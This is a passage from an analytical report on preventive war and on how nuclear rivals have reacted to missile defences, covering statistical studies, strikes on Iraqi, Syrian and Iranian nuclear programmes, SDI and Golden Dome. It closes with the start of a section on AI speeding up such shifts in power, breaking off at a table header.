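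Throughout these weeks China hid, dispersed, prepared for a long war and negotiated. It did not strike first, even though its leaders believed for nearly two months that a disarming attack might be close. Its few missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and using them would have brought on the attack it feared. China also had a reason to wait because its arsenal was growing, as the Soviet Union's had been in the early 1950s. A rival facing a missile defence might lack that reason.

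The alert was still dangerous. Lin gave the order without Mao's prior approval, though he insisted that only Mao could authorise a launch. The order included a type of missile that was not yet operational, so Lin may not have known exactly what weapons he had. If Soviet intelligence had seen Chinese missiles being readied, Soviet commanders might have thought that China was about to attack. The Soviet Union's own threats would then have given it a reason to attack preemptively as well as preventively.

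## Statistics on preventive war and the record of strikes on weapons programmes

The governments in the archives expected to lose an advantage and decided not to attack. A handful of decisions cannot show how often states in that position go to war, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of states. Their main difficulty is that preventive war depends on what leaders expect, which no dataset records, so each study must use a measurable proxy.

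### Expected shifts and the outbreak of war

Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) reports what he described as the first general statistical test of the preventive motive. He defined the motive so that he could identify it in data on pairs of states, counted how often it was present when they fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present in wars but had no consistent effect on their likelihood. A motive can be present in most wars and still not help predict them if it is also common in peacetime.

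The main weakness is the measure of leaders' fear of decline, because errors in it could hide a real effect. Suppose leaders fear decline in a fifth of all cases, and the fear doubles the yearly risk of war from 1 to 2 percent. A measure that correctly flags 60 percent of the fearful cases and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others would show a risk of 1.33 percent in the flagged cases and 1.13 percent in the rest. The doubling would look like an increase of less than a fifth, which a study could easily miss.

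Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power, and used the forecasts in place of observed power. With this measure, the preventive motive does seem to matter. As one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rises, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

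The forecasts still come from the model, not from the leaders. A model that learns from past trends will also be bad at predicting a sudden technical breakthrough, the kind of shift a missile defence might bring. Because wars are rare, peace remains the likely outcome even when the risk of war rises by a large proportion. If two states had a 1 in 500 chance of war each year, doubling it for six years would raise the total risk over that period from about 1.2 to 2.4 percent.

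### Which programmes states attack

A nuclear programme is a more visible sign of a coming shift in power. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, or seriously considered doing so. They found that governments were more likely to do either if they had fought the other state before, if it was highly authoritarian, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests.

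The original study's estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 when they re-ran the analysis with the original data and code.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. None of the targets in the study had nuclear weapons, so it does not show that this finding applies to nuclear powers, though it would be alarming if it did. The data also count serious consideration of an attack as evidence of willingness to attack, even when a government planned a raid and then abandoned the plan out of fear, which is equally good evidence of deterrence.

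Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of individual episodes, describes several such cases. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme, but settled for a deal that temporarily froze it.

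Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, assumes that a shift in power is coming and asks which shifts are most dangerous. In the standard bargaining model, the fall in power needed to cause war does not depend on the declining state's initial strength. Schub adds two considerations. Fighting a weak state brings smaller losses than fighting a strong one, and the result is more certain, which matters to leaders who dislike risk. Measured by the variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one side's chance of winning, uncertainty is 0.25 at even odds but less than 0.05 when that chance is 95 percent. A very strong state should therefore be willing to attack over a smaller shift than a state closer to parity would.

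In a poster on this research, Schub tests the idea on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts in capability between major powers, using military spending to measure the initial balance. He compares a pair near parity, Egypt and Iraq, with a very unequal one, the United States and Iraq. Moving from the near-equal balance to the unequal one raises the estimated chance of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 percent.

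Schub acknowledges his study's main weakness, that states do not face shifts in power at random. A weak state may start a bomb programme because a powerful enemy already threatens it, and the same hostility may then lead to the attack. The study also cannot show whether a coming shift makes conflict more likely, because it includes no cases without one.

### Do states jump through windows?

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), written during the American argument over the window of vulnerability, found that states seldom attack when they have a temporary military advantage. Lebow argued that a favourable military balance is rarely reason enough for leaders, who go to war when they come to believe that only force will achieve something important to them. German history gives him some support. Germany could hardly have hoped for a better moment to attack Russia than 1905, when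 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. It went to war nine years later, when Russia was much stronger.

Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), gives windows far more weight. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably came from windows or from false beliefs about them. In his account, windows also add to the danger indirectly, as declining states hurry negotiations or abandon them because of the commitment problem, while rising states hide their grievances to avoid provoking an attack. He thinks real windows are rare and imagined ones common, so a government can go to war over a shift that would never have ruined it.

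Much of the disagreement between Van Evera and Lebow comes from the cases they study. Van Evera mostly starts from wars and looks for the motive, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Lebow is interested in the times when states had a window of opportunity to attack and didn't. If leaders feared decline in nine wars out of ten, and also in hundreds of years of peace, both men would be right about their own evidence.

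Van Evera admits that a test across all of history would take years, because it would require measuring each window's actual and perceived size. He instead examines three cases: Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He picked Japan and Germany partly because their perceived windows were very large, so his cases show how a window affects decisions but not how often it leads to war.

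His Japanese case is the closest historical match to a rival facing a disarming defence. Japan began a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until 1940. Japan therefore expected to have naval superiority in the Pacific for only a year or two. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in July 1941, Japanese planners calculated that the navy would run out of fuel within two years. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told colleagues that if they sat tight, Japan would become a third-class nation.

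The deadline made their reasoning worse. When two cabinet members asked for one more day to think in late October, Tojo insisted on a decision within two days, even if they had to meet all night. The leadership group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. Japan's attack on a country with many times its war potential shows that a weaker state can persuade itself to start a preventive war, although Tojo's government did not expect its cities to be destroyed within the hour.

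Preemptive wars are rarer still. The political scientist Dan Reiter, cited by Van Evera, counted only three among 67 wars since 1815: the First World War, the war between the United States and China in Korea, and the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. It is reasonable to conclude, as Reiter did, that such wars almost never happen, and also reasonable to answer, as Van Evera does, that preemption deserves some attention because it helped cause three major wars in 180 years.

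### Osirak and al Kibar

Reiter also reviewed attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes in a chapter of a 2006 book edited by Keller and Mitchell, and judged that they had generally been ineffective and sometimes counterproductive. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found a more mixed record, with some strikes delaying the target. Most of the strikes took place during wars already under way. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not, so they are better tests of a preventive strike in peacetime.

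Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, and Israel gave two reasons for not waiting. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced three, four or five bombs. The Israeli government also said the reactor would soon be running, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

It is much less clear whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb. In an earlier article on the raid, Reiter argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the raid led to a much more focused and determined weapons effort, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of nuclear capability by the 1991 Gulf War.

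The raid ended one route to a bomb, and Iraq never completed another, mostly because of the war and the inspections that followed it. Even the 1991 bombing missed some plants, partly because American planners did not know they existed, as Fuhrmann recounts. One enrichment plant survived largely intact until the United States hit it with cruise missiles in 1993.

Syria is the best case for a limited strike. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. The deadline for attacking was again the day the reactor would start running. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because he expected a severe political reaction to an unannounced attack. He was wrong about the reaction, since few governments condemned Israel.

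Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning what had stood there. No evidence has emerged that it built another reactor before Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, so the setback was effectively permanent. This outcome was possible because Syria had a single plant that depended on foreign help, had kept the plant secret and so could not easily complain, and was fighting a civil war from 2011.

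### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had a much larger programme, with several sites and decades of experience. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps a few months. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one. The two statements are compatible, because Netanyahu was describing what Iran could do. According to Middle East Eye, American agencies thought Iran would need roughly three to six months once it decided to build a weapon.

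The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly a new one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of only a few months, while President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. American agencies later estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a bomb. York (2026), in the newspaper column *Iran deal renews question*, thinks the 2025 bombing set Iran back at least one or two years. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts the delay at three to five years.

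The most useful figure for judging the strike is the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, counted from the day it decided to do so. The bombing added three to nine months to the earlier estimate. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that the figure was the same in May 2026, which suggests that Iran had recovered little. The longer estimates may include the time needed to rebuild the whole industry, which Iran would not have to do to make a few bombs.

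Iran could do so because of the uranium it had already enriched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. This could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency has not been able to check the stockpile since the bombing, but believes much of the uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan.

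Iran responded to the attack on its programme mainly by shutting inspectors out. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, though it has remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) notes. By 19 November 2026 it had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

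By bombing Iran, the attackers lost a chance to learn about its new plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The bombing began that morning, so they had to cancel. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration gave different reasons for the war, including setting back the nuclear programme, a preventive aim, and preempting an Iranian missile attack. Most of the strikes hit command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, although Israel also bombed some important nuclear facilities. After two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed.

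The two sides had a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but it did not hold. By 21 July the United States had bombed Iran for ten nights in a row. *US Intelligence Assessment Says the US Cannot Bomb Iran Into Capitulation* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American intelligence did not expect the strikes to change Iran's negotiating position. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that in late August Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the war was depleting American military stocks. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again.

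The 2025 campaign looked like a successful limited strike at the time because the fighting stopped after twelve days. Eight months later the same governments were in a much larger war, partly over the same programme. The strike did not prevent that war, though it may not have caused it. It also left both attackers less able to tell whether the danger from the programme was growing.

### The attacks that nobody made

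Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments usually choose targets that cannot do them great harm. The record of strikes therefore shows what happens when an attack seems fairly safe, and it would be a mistake to infer that nuclear powers would be as willing to attack each other.

The record of plans has a similar gap. A government that immediately dismisses an attack as suicidal will not order a feasibility study, so historians will find no plan. The invented figures below show how this gap can mislead.

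| Target's ability to retaliate | Governments that feel threatened | Governments that leave a record of a plan | Governments that strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Slight | 50 | 40 | 20 |

Forty percent of governments attack when the target is weak, compared with 10 percent when it is dangerous. Yet in both rows half of the recorded plans lead to a strike, so a historian working only from the plans would conclude that retaliation makes no difference. Statisticians can reduce this problem by including every pair of hostile states, whether or not anyone made a plan. But they need enough cases with nuclear-armed targets to learn anything about them, and very few exist.

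Fuhrmann lists only a few cases in which a state attacked a nuclear power or considered doing so. Besides the American and Soviet deliberations of the 1950s and 1969, Libya wanted to bomb Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona after the Osirak raid, but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed by a wide margin and Israel did not retaliate. So a nuclear power can suffer a limited attack on a sensitive site without escalating, though Israel might have responded very differently if the missiles had wrecked the plant.

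Selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are. Governments may attack only the programmes that diplomacy and sabotage have failed to stop, and these belong to the most determined states. Iraq's efforts after the 1981 strike may partly reflect how much Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb.

### From reactors to missile defences

The statistical results fit the builder better than the rival. Schub found that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts with a large advantage. That would describe a builder whose defence works against a weakened force but will soon lose its edge. However, a large nuclear rival differs from the states in his nuclear cases, because even a few surviving warheads could make a one-sided war ruinous for the winner. Adjusting for military spending does not make the estimates from Iraq and Iran applicable to a builder facing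 such a rival.

The builder of the defence would have to find and destroy its rival's existing warheads as well as the factories making new missiles, and any warheads it missed could be used against it at once. The strikes on Iran left a similar problem with uranium. American and Israeli planners had watched the country for decades, but seventeen months after the first strikes nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where all the material was.

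The record of strikes on single plants is slightly more encouraging for the rival. A missile defence may depend on a few large radars, which are hard to hide and slow to replace, much as the Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one reactor. A defence spread over hundreds of satellites would be more like Iran's programme. The builder would also be richer than any state in this record and would not need foreign help to rebuild.

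The rival might not need a long delay, though. In the invented timeline, two years would be enough. If each strike gained nine months, the most that the American estimates imply for Iran, the rival would need three strikes. With an 80 percent chance of success each time, all three would succeed only about half the time. If each carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear retaliation, the combined risk would be 27 percent. The builder would expect the second and third strikes and would probably end any inspections after the first, as Iran did, so the rival would have to guess how much of the defence was left.

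## How rivals have reacted to missile defence programmes, 1983 to 2026

Since 1983 the United States has started three programmes that alarmed its nuclear rivals: Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the interceptors that George W. Bush deployed after leaving the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and Donald Trump's Golden Dome. Russia and China have protested and worked on weapons that could get past the defences, but they have not attacked any of the programmes.

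### What Soviet leaders feared from SDI

Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. In April he told a German magazine that Americans who expected a defence to protect them from retaliation might soon feel "the temptation to reach out for the firing button". Lambeth and Lewis (1988) quote the interview in *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a RAND study.

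Andropov worried that American defences could stop a Soviet retaliation already weakened by a first strike, and American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. In an estimate that Podvig quotes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, they doubted that Soviet leaders would trust their defences to stop a full American attack, but thought the leaders would value them for "reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". The United States was also about to deploy accurate new missiles, some of them in Europe, only minutes from Soviet targets. Moscow therefore saw SDI as one part of a coordinated effort to change the balance.

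Soviet leaders protested quickly but took much longer to act. The Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons programmes, had about 20 meetings on its agenda for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found none that dealt with SDI. Another commission, under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. If Soviet leaders accepted that estimate, they could expect to be safe for another 17 years and had little reason to risk a nuclear war immediately.

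Lambeth and Lewis thought that Soviet leaders were less afraid of war than they claimed, and mainly feared that SDI would devalue the missile force on which their country's standing as a superpower rested. They added that a well-informed Soviet planner could reasonably bet that the United States would abandon the programme, because it had often abandoned strategic defences when money was short. Such a planner would have been right, since the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993.

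### What Soviet planners prepared

In July 1985 the Soviet government approved a large research programme on missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it decided to build a layered defence of its own. Podvig finds that few of the projects were new, and that the defence industry used SDI to win money for work it already wanted to do. But planners had a clear purpose for the anti-satellite weapons, which was to destroy American military satellites, particularly those in SDI's space-based layer.

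The Soviet leadership turned to cheaper responses after Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. Two days later the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, asked for faster work on countermeasures. In 1987 the government approved one programme to help missiles penetrate a defence and another to attack the defence's satellites.

| Project | How it would defeat the defence | What became of it |
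|---|---|---|
| Skif | A laser in orbit would attack satellites | A mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work stopped that year |
| Kamin | Mines in orbit would explode near satellites | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
| Naryad-V | Missiles in silos would launch interceptors at satellites | One suborbital test in 1990 |
| IS-MU | Rockets would launch interceptors at satellites | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
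| Modular missile | Each missile would split early into five to ten rockets, giving the defence more targets | Studied but never built |
| Albatros | A warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid detection | Two tests in 1990 and another in 2004 |

Podvig describes no plan to attack the United States before it finished the defence, and no decision about when to use the anti-satellite weapons. He relies mainly on the papers of one Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry. War plans would have been in the General Staff's files, so their absence from these papers is only modest evidence that none existed.

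Some of the weapons would have been useful for an early strike as well as in a war. The Soviet Union could have placed mines beside American satellites in peacetime and set them off at any time. When Soviet diplomats tried to cancel IS-MU, the industry replied that the country would need it to destroy missile defence satellites or as leverage in negotiations.

In a 1986 book for Western readers, the Soviet scientist Velikhov and two colleagues proposed attacking the satellites with mines, ground-based lasers, debris or nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere. They thought an attacker would need only to "break a hole in" the system for its missiles, not destroy all of it. Their stated aim was to keep the ability to retaliate.

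The scientists estimated that countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 percent as much as SDI. Lambeth and Lewis thought that figure was far too low and cited an estimate that keeping Soviet missiles effective against interceptors in space would cost about $12 billion over two decades. That was roughly the price of re-equipping the Soviet fighter force with a new aircraft. Even at the higher price, countermeasures would have cost the Soviet Union far less than a war.

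Confidence in these plans made diplomacy easier. In 1987 Moscow stopped requiring limits on SDI before it would reduce its own weapons. It never deployed the planned missile countermeasures, because it had designed them for use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### Reagan's offer to share the technology

Reagan tried to answer the first-strike charge by offering to share SDI with the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find the offer credible. At Reykjavik he told Reagan that the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery, so it was unlikely to share its most advanced defences.

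Reagan may well have been sincere in offering to share the technology with the Soviet Union, but he could not bind his successors. He would leave office in January 1989, years before there was anything to share, and a later president with a working defence would have had good reason not to share it. Doing so would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the American system. If the United States shared the technology only after deploying its own defence, the Soviet Union would still have been exposed for some time.

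Gorbachev asked the United States to confine SDI research to the laboratory, starting immediately and lasting at least ten years. RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, says Moscow feared that tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there. Reagan refused because he thought Congress would not fund a programme under such a limit, and the summit ended without a deal.

### After the ABM Treaty

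The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002. Over the next 15 years the United States installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small number of long-range missiles. It also put shorter-range interceptors in Romania and later in Poland.

In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new delivery systems and called them a direct response to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as Lamb and Grego (2026) recount in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. One of them was Avangard, a gliding warhead that grew out of the Albatros project. Russia put it into service in 2019, 17 years after the treaty ended. The delay did Russia little harm because its existing missiles could easily overwhelm the 44 US interceptors.

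China had more to fear from a small defence than Russia did, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. It has since fielded mobile missiles, put several warheads on some of its older ones, and built more than 300 new silos. In 2021 it tested a weapon that travelled most of the way round the Earth before gliding. Missile defence was probably only one reason for this buildup. The fastest growth began around 2020, long after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002, and China also worried about accurate American conventional weapons.

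### Golden Dome in late 2026

On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by "peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight when its engines are burning. Trump also called for weapons that could defeat missiles before launch. A planner in Moscow could conclude that these weapons and the interceptors would together form a disarming capability.

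General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since described a narrower goal. In September 2026 he said the programme would prioritise stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. Protecting leaders who could order retaliation might strengthen deterrence, much as interceptors around missile silos would. But interceptors in orbit would pass over Russian and Chinese missile fields whatever their official purpose.

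Guetlein plans to connect existing defences by 2028 and add new technology by 2035. The interceptor constellation does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting all of Trump's aims would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Guetlein puts the cost of his programme at $185 billion over ten years, less than a third as much per year.

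Golden Dome's funding is uncertain, so a rival that attacked now would risk nuclear war over a programme that Congress may cancel. By September the Senate's majority leader thought Congress was unlikely to pass the extra spending bill meant to supply $18 billion for 2027. The head of the programme has warned that it would probably end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, says that work is continuing with money already committed. Waterman (2026) reports in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* that a former defence official doubts the programme will outlast Trump's presidency.

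Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025 and objected to its plans to destroy missiles before launch. In October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry told a United Nations committee that the programme was meant to let the United States use or threaten force in space, from space and against objects in space. He did not threaten to attack it in the remarks quoted in RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026).

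Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first. Sputnik's *俄外交部副部长* (2026) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that in the worst case Russia might use them against aggressors who deliberately violated its territory, including some without nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists missile defences and weapons in space among the dangers that its nuclear forces should deter, but it does not list their deployment among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

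Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise rules out a nuclear strike on a half-built missile defence, but not a conventional attack on the defence's satellites.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Lamb and Grego point out that Russia can now quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Russia therefore has less reason to fear a closing window than the rival in the earlier timeline, which had to wait for a new missile.

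But the treaty also limited the builder. Suppose the rival has 300 missiles with four warheads each, and the builder can destroy nine missiles in ten. The rival then has 120 warheads left, and if the defence stops 100, 20 get through. If the rival puts six warheads on each missile, 180 survive and 80 get through. If the builder also adds warheads and can then destroy 19 missiles in 20, 90 survive and the defence stops them all.

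The end of the treaty also makes it harder for each side to know what the other has deployed, though inspections had already stopped in 2020. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that Moscow saw signs of American interest in discussing strategic stability, but that no such talks were under way, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026).

### Can an ineffective defence be dangerous?

Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that there is no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack. Such a defence would have to stop hundreds or thousands of missiles or their warheads, hidden among decoys. They expect that for the next 15 years the current interceptors in Alaska and California will remain unreliable against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

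In their November article, Lamb and Grego explain why they still consider Golden Dome dangerous. Russia and China can see its enormous budget and its stated aim of stopping their missiles, and they have to prepare for what it might become. They will therefore add warheads and develop weapons to evade or destroy the system, so Americans would face a larger threat even if the defence never worked. A working boost-phase defence would also have to fire almost at once, because a solid-fuelled missile burns for only about three minutes. This would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

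Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon policy chief who defended SDI, answered the argument about haste in his introduction to *Security Implications of SDI* (Simon, 1990). He argued that nuclear missiles already forced leaders to make rushed decisions, and that a defence could respond to a warning without causing a catastrophe. This is a good point about false alarms, since an interceptor fired by mistake does far less harm than a nuclear missile. But a rival that saw hundreds of interceptors firing might think an attack had begun.

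Iklé also denied that the transition would be a dangerous passage between two safe positions. He thought the existing balance was already unstable and that each step towards defence could improve security "if we do things right". The Heritage Foundation made a similar case for early, partial defences. Writers at the National Institute for Public Policy, who favour stronger homeland defences today, argue that American restraint has not stopped rivals from building, and the Soviet build-up after 1972 supports their argument.

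The Soviet response to SDI partly supports each side of the debate. Podvig found that the programme did not discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles and led to new work on penetrating defences, which fits Lamb and Grego's argument. But few of the projects went beyond paper studies, and their cost put no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy. Golden Dome may provoke a stronger reaction, because Russia can add warheads quickly and China is already expanding its forces.

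Lamb and Grego's argument also implies that a rival preparing many years ahead for the other side's missile defence has less reason to start a preventive war, because it may never reach the point of losing its deterrent. But more warheads would then be ready for use if a crisis got out of control.

A smaller defence might not avoid the problem. Some experts want one that could stop a limited Russian or Chinese attack of perhaps 60 warheads, or an unauthorised launch of about 100 from a Russian submarine. Much the same system might stop a weakened retaliation after a first strike, which Lamb and Grego list among the possible purposes of a smaller defence. A rival could not tell from the number of interceptors which purpose the builder intended.

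### Striking a half-built constellation

A limited preventive strike in space can look much less drastic than a war. It would kill nobody directly and hit no one's territory, and a rival that used jamming, lasers or a cyberattack might be able to deny responsibility. Governments sometimes react mildly to the loss of unmanned equipment. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory air strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate.

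Stopping the programme this way would be much harder. Suppose the builder plans 2,000 interceptor satellites, has 1,000 in orbit and can launch 100 a month. Destroying all of those in orbit would set it back ten months, well short of the two years the rival needed in the earlier timeline. The rival would also need a huge arsenal. Soviet planners discussed at most about 100 Naryad-V interceptors, which could have destroyed only a tenth of these 1,000 satellites. The few large battle stations in some 1980s designs would have been more tempting targets.

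The rival could strike earlier, when the builder has only 50 test satellites in orbit. But it would then be risking war with very little evidence that the full system would work, and the builder would still have its designs and factories.

Opening a temporary hole in the constellation is easier. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most are out of range of any given missile field at any moment. If 2 percent of the 2,000 interceptors were in range, the rival would have to disable only 40 just before launching its missiles. This would help in a war but would not stop the programme in peacetime. A rival confident of opening such a hole could let the builder finish the constellation.

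A nuclear explosion in space might disable a large part of the constellation at once. An American test in 1962 damaged several satellites, some over the following months. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Moscow denied. Such an explosion would also damage the attacker's satellites and those of neutral countries, and few governments would regard it as a limited strike.

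The builder might not treat even a conventional strike as limited. A state planning a nuclear attack would have good reason to blind the defence first, so the builder would have to decide within minutes whether missiles were about to follow. The strike might also damage satellites that warn of nuclear attack or carry orders to nuclear forces. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that an attack on its warning or nuclear command systems could justify a nuclear response. The builder could instead bomb the rival's anti-satellite bases, which would spread the war to the rival's territory.

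Debris would also make the strike hard to contain. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, it created more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. Destroying hundreds of satellites could ruin orbits that the rival and its friends depend on.

Russia has threatened to strike missile defences on the ground. In November 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev said he had ordered the armed forces to prepare ways of disabling the control systems of the planned American missile defence in Europe. In May 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the General Staff, said Russia would use force preemptively if the situation worsened. A situation can worsen without an attack being imminent, so his threat also covered a preventive strike.

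The United States opened a missile defence site in Romania in 2016 and another in Poland in 2024. Russia attacked neither, even while NATO countries were arming Ukraine against it. In November 2024 its Foreign Ministry said only that the Polish site was on a list of priority targets for possible destruction. This restraint is weak evidence of how a rival would react to a more capable defence, because the sites hold a few dozen interceptors intended mainly for missiles from the Middle East, and because attacking them would have risked war with NATO.

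### Weak defences and cheap remedies

In every case from SDI to Golden Dome, rivals have built or planned countermeasures. This fits the bargaining and exchange models and counts against the fourth premise, that no peaceful remedy will suffice.

But no missile defence has come close to disarming a major nuclear power. Russia has about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. If a first strike left it with 5 percent of them, it could still retaliate with about 85. If American crews fired four of their 44 interceptors at each warhead, they could engage only 11. Russia has therefore never had to choose between attacking and losing its deterrent. China came closer to that choice in the years after 2002, but the American defence was then small and unreliable, and China had time to expand its arsenal.

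These failures may also affect how a future rival judges a defence that works. After forty years of correctly expecting American programmes to fail, it might dismiss early signs of success and start building countermeasures late. It would then have less time to restore its deterrent by building them.

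## Scenario studies and war games about an AI-driven shift in power

Since the ABM Treaty ended, Russia and China have had more than twenty years to prepare for an American missile defence that works, and Golden Dome's schedule still runs to 2035. Some recent writers think most of this time could disappear with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A country with such an AI might design a defence in months rather than years. Its rival would then have less time to bargain, build new missiles or find out whether the threat was real.

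### How much warning would remain

The October 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of them saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

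Both views fit the invented timeline, in which the builder needs six years to finish its defence and the rival needs eight to field new missiles. Suppose each side spends half its time on design and testing, which AI makes ten times faster, and half on manufacturing and deployment, which AI does not speed up.

| Who has the AI | Defence works after | Rival's new missiles arrive after | Time the rival spends without a deterrent |
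|---|---|---|---|
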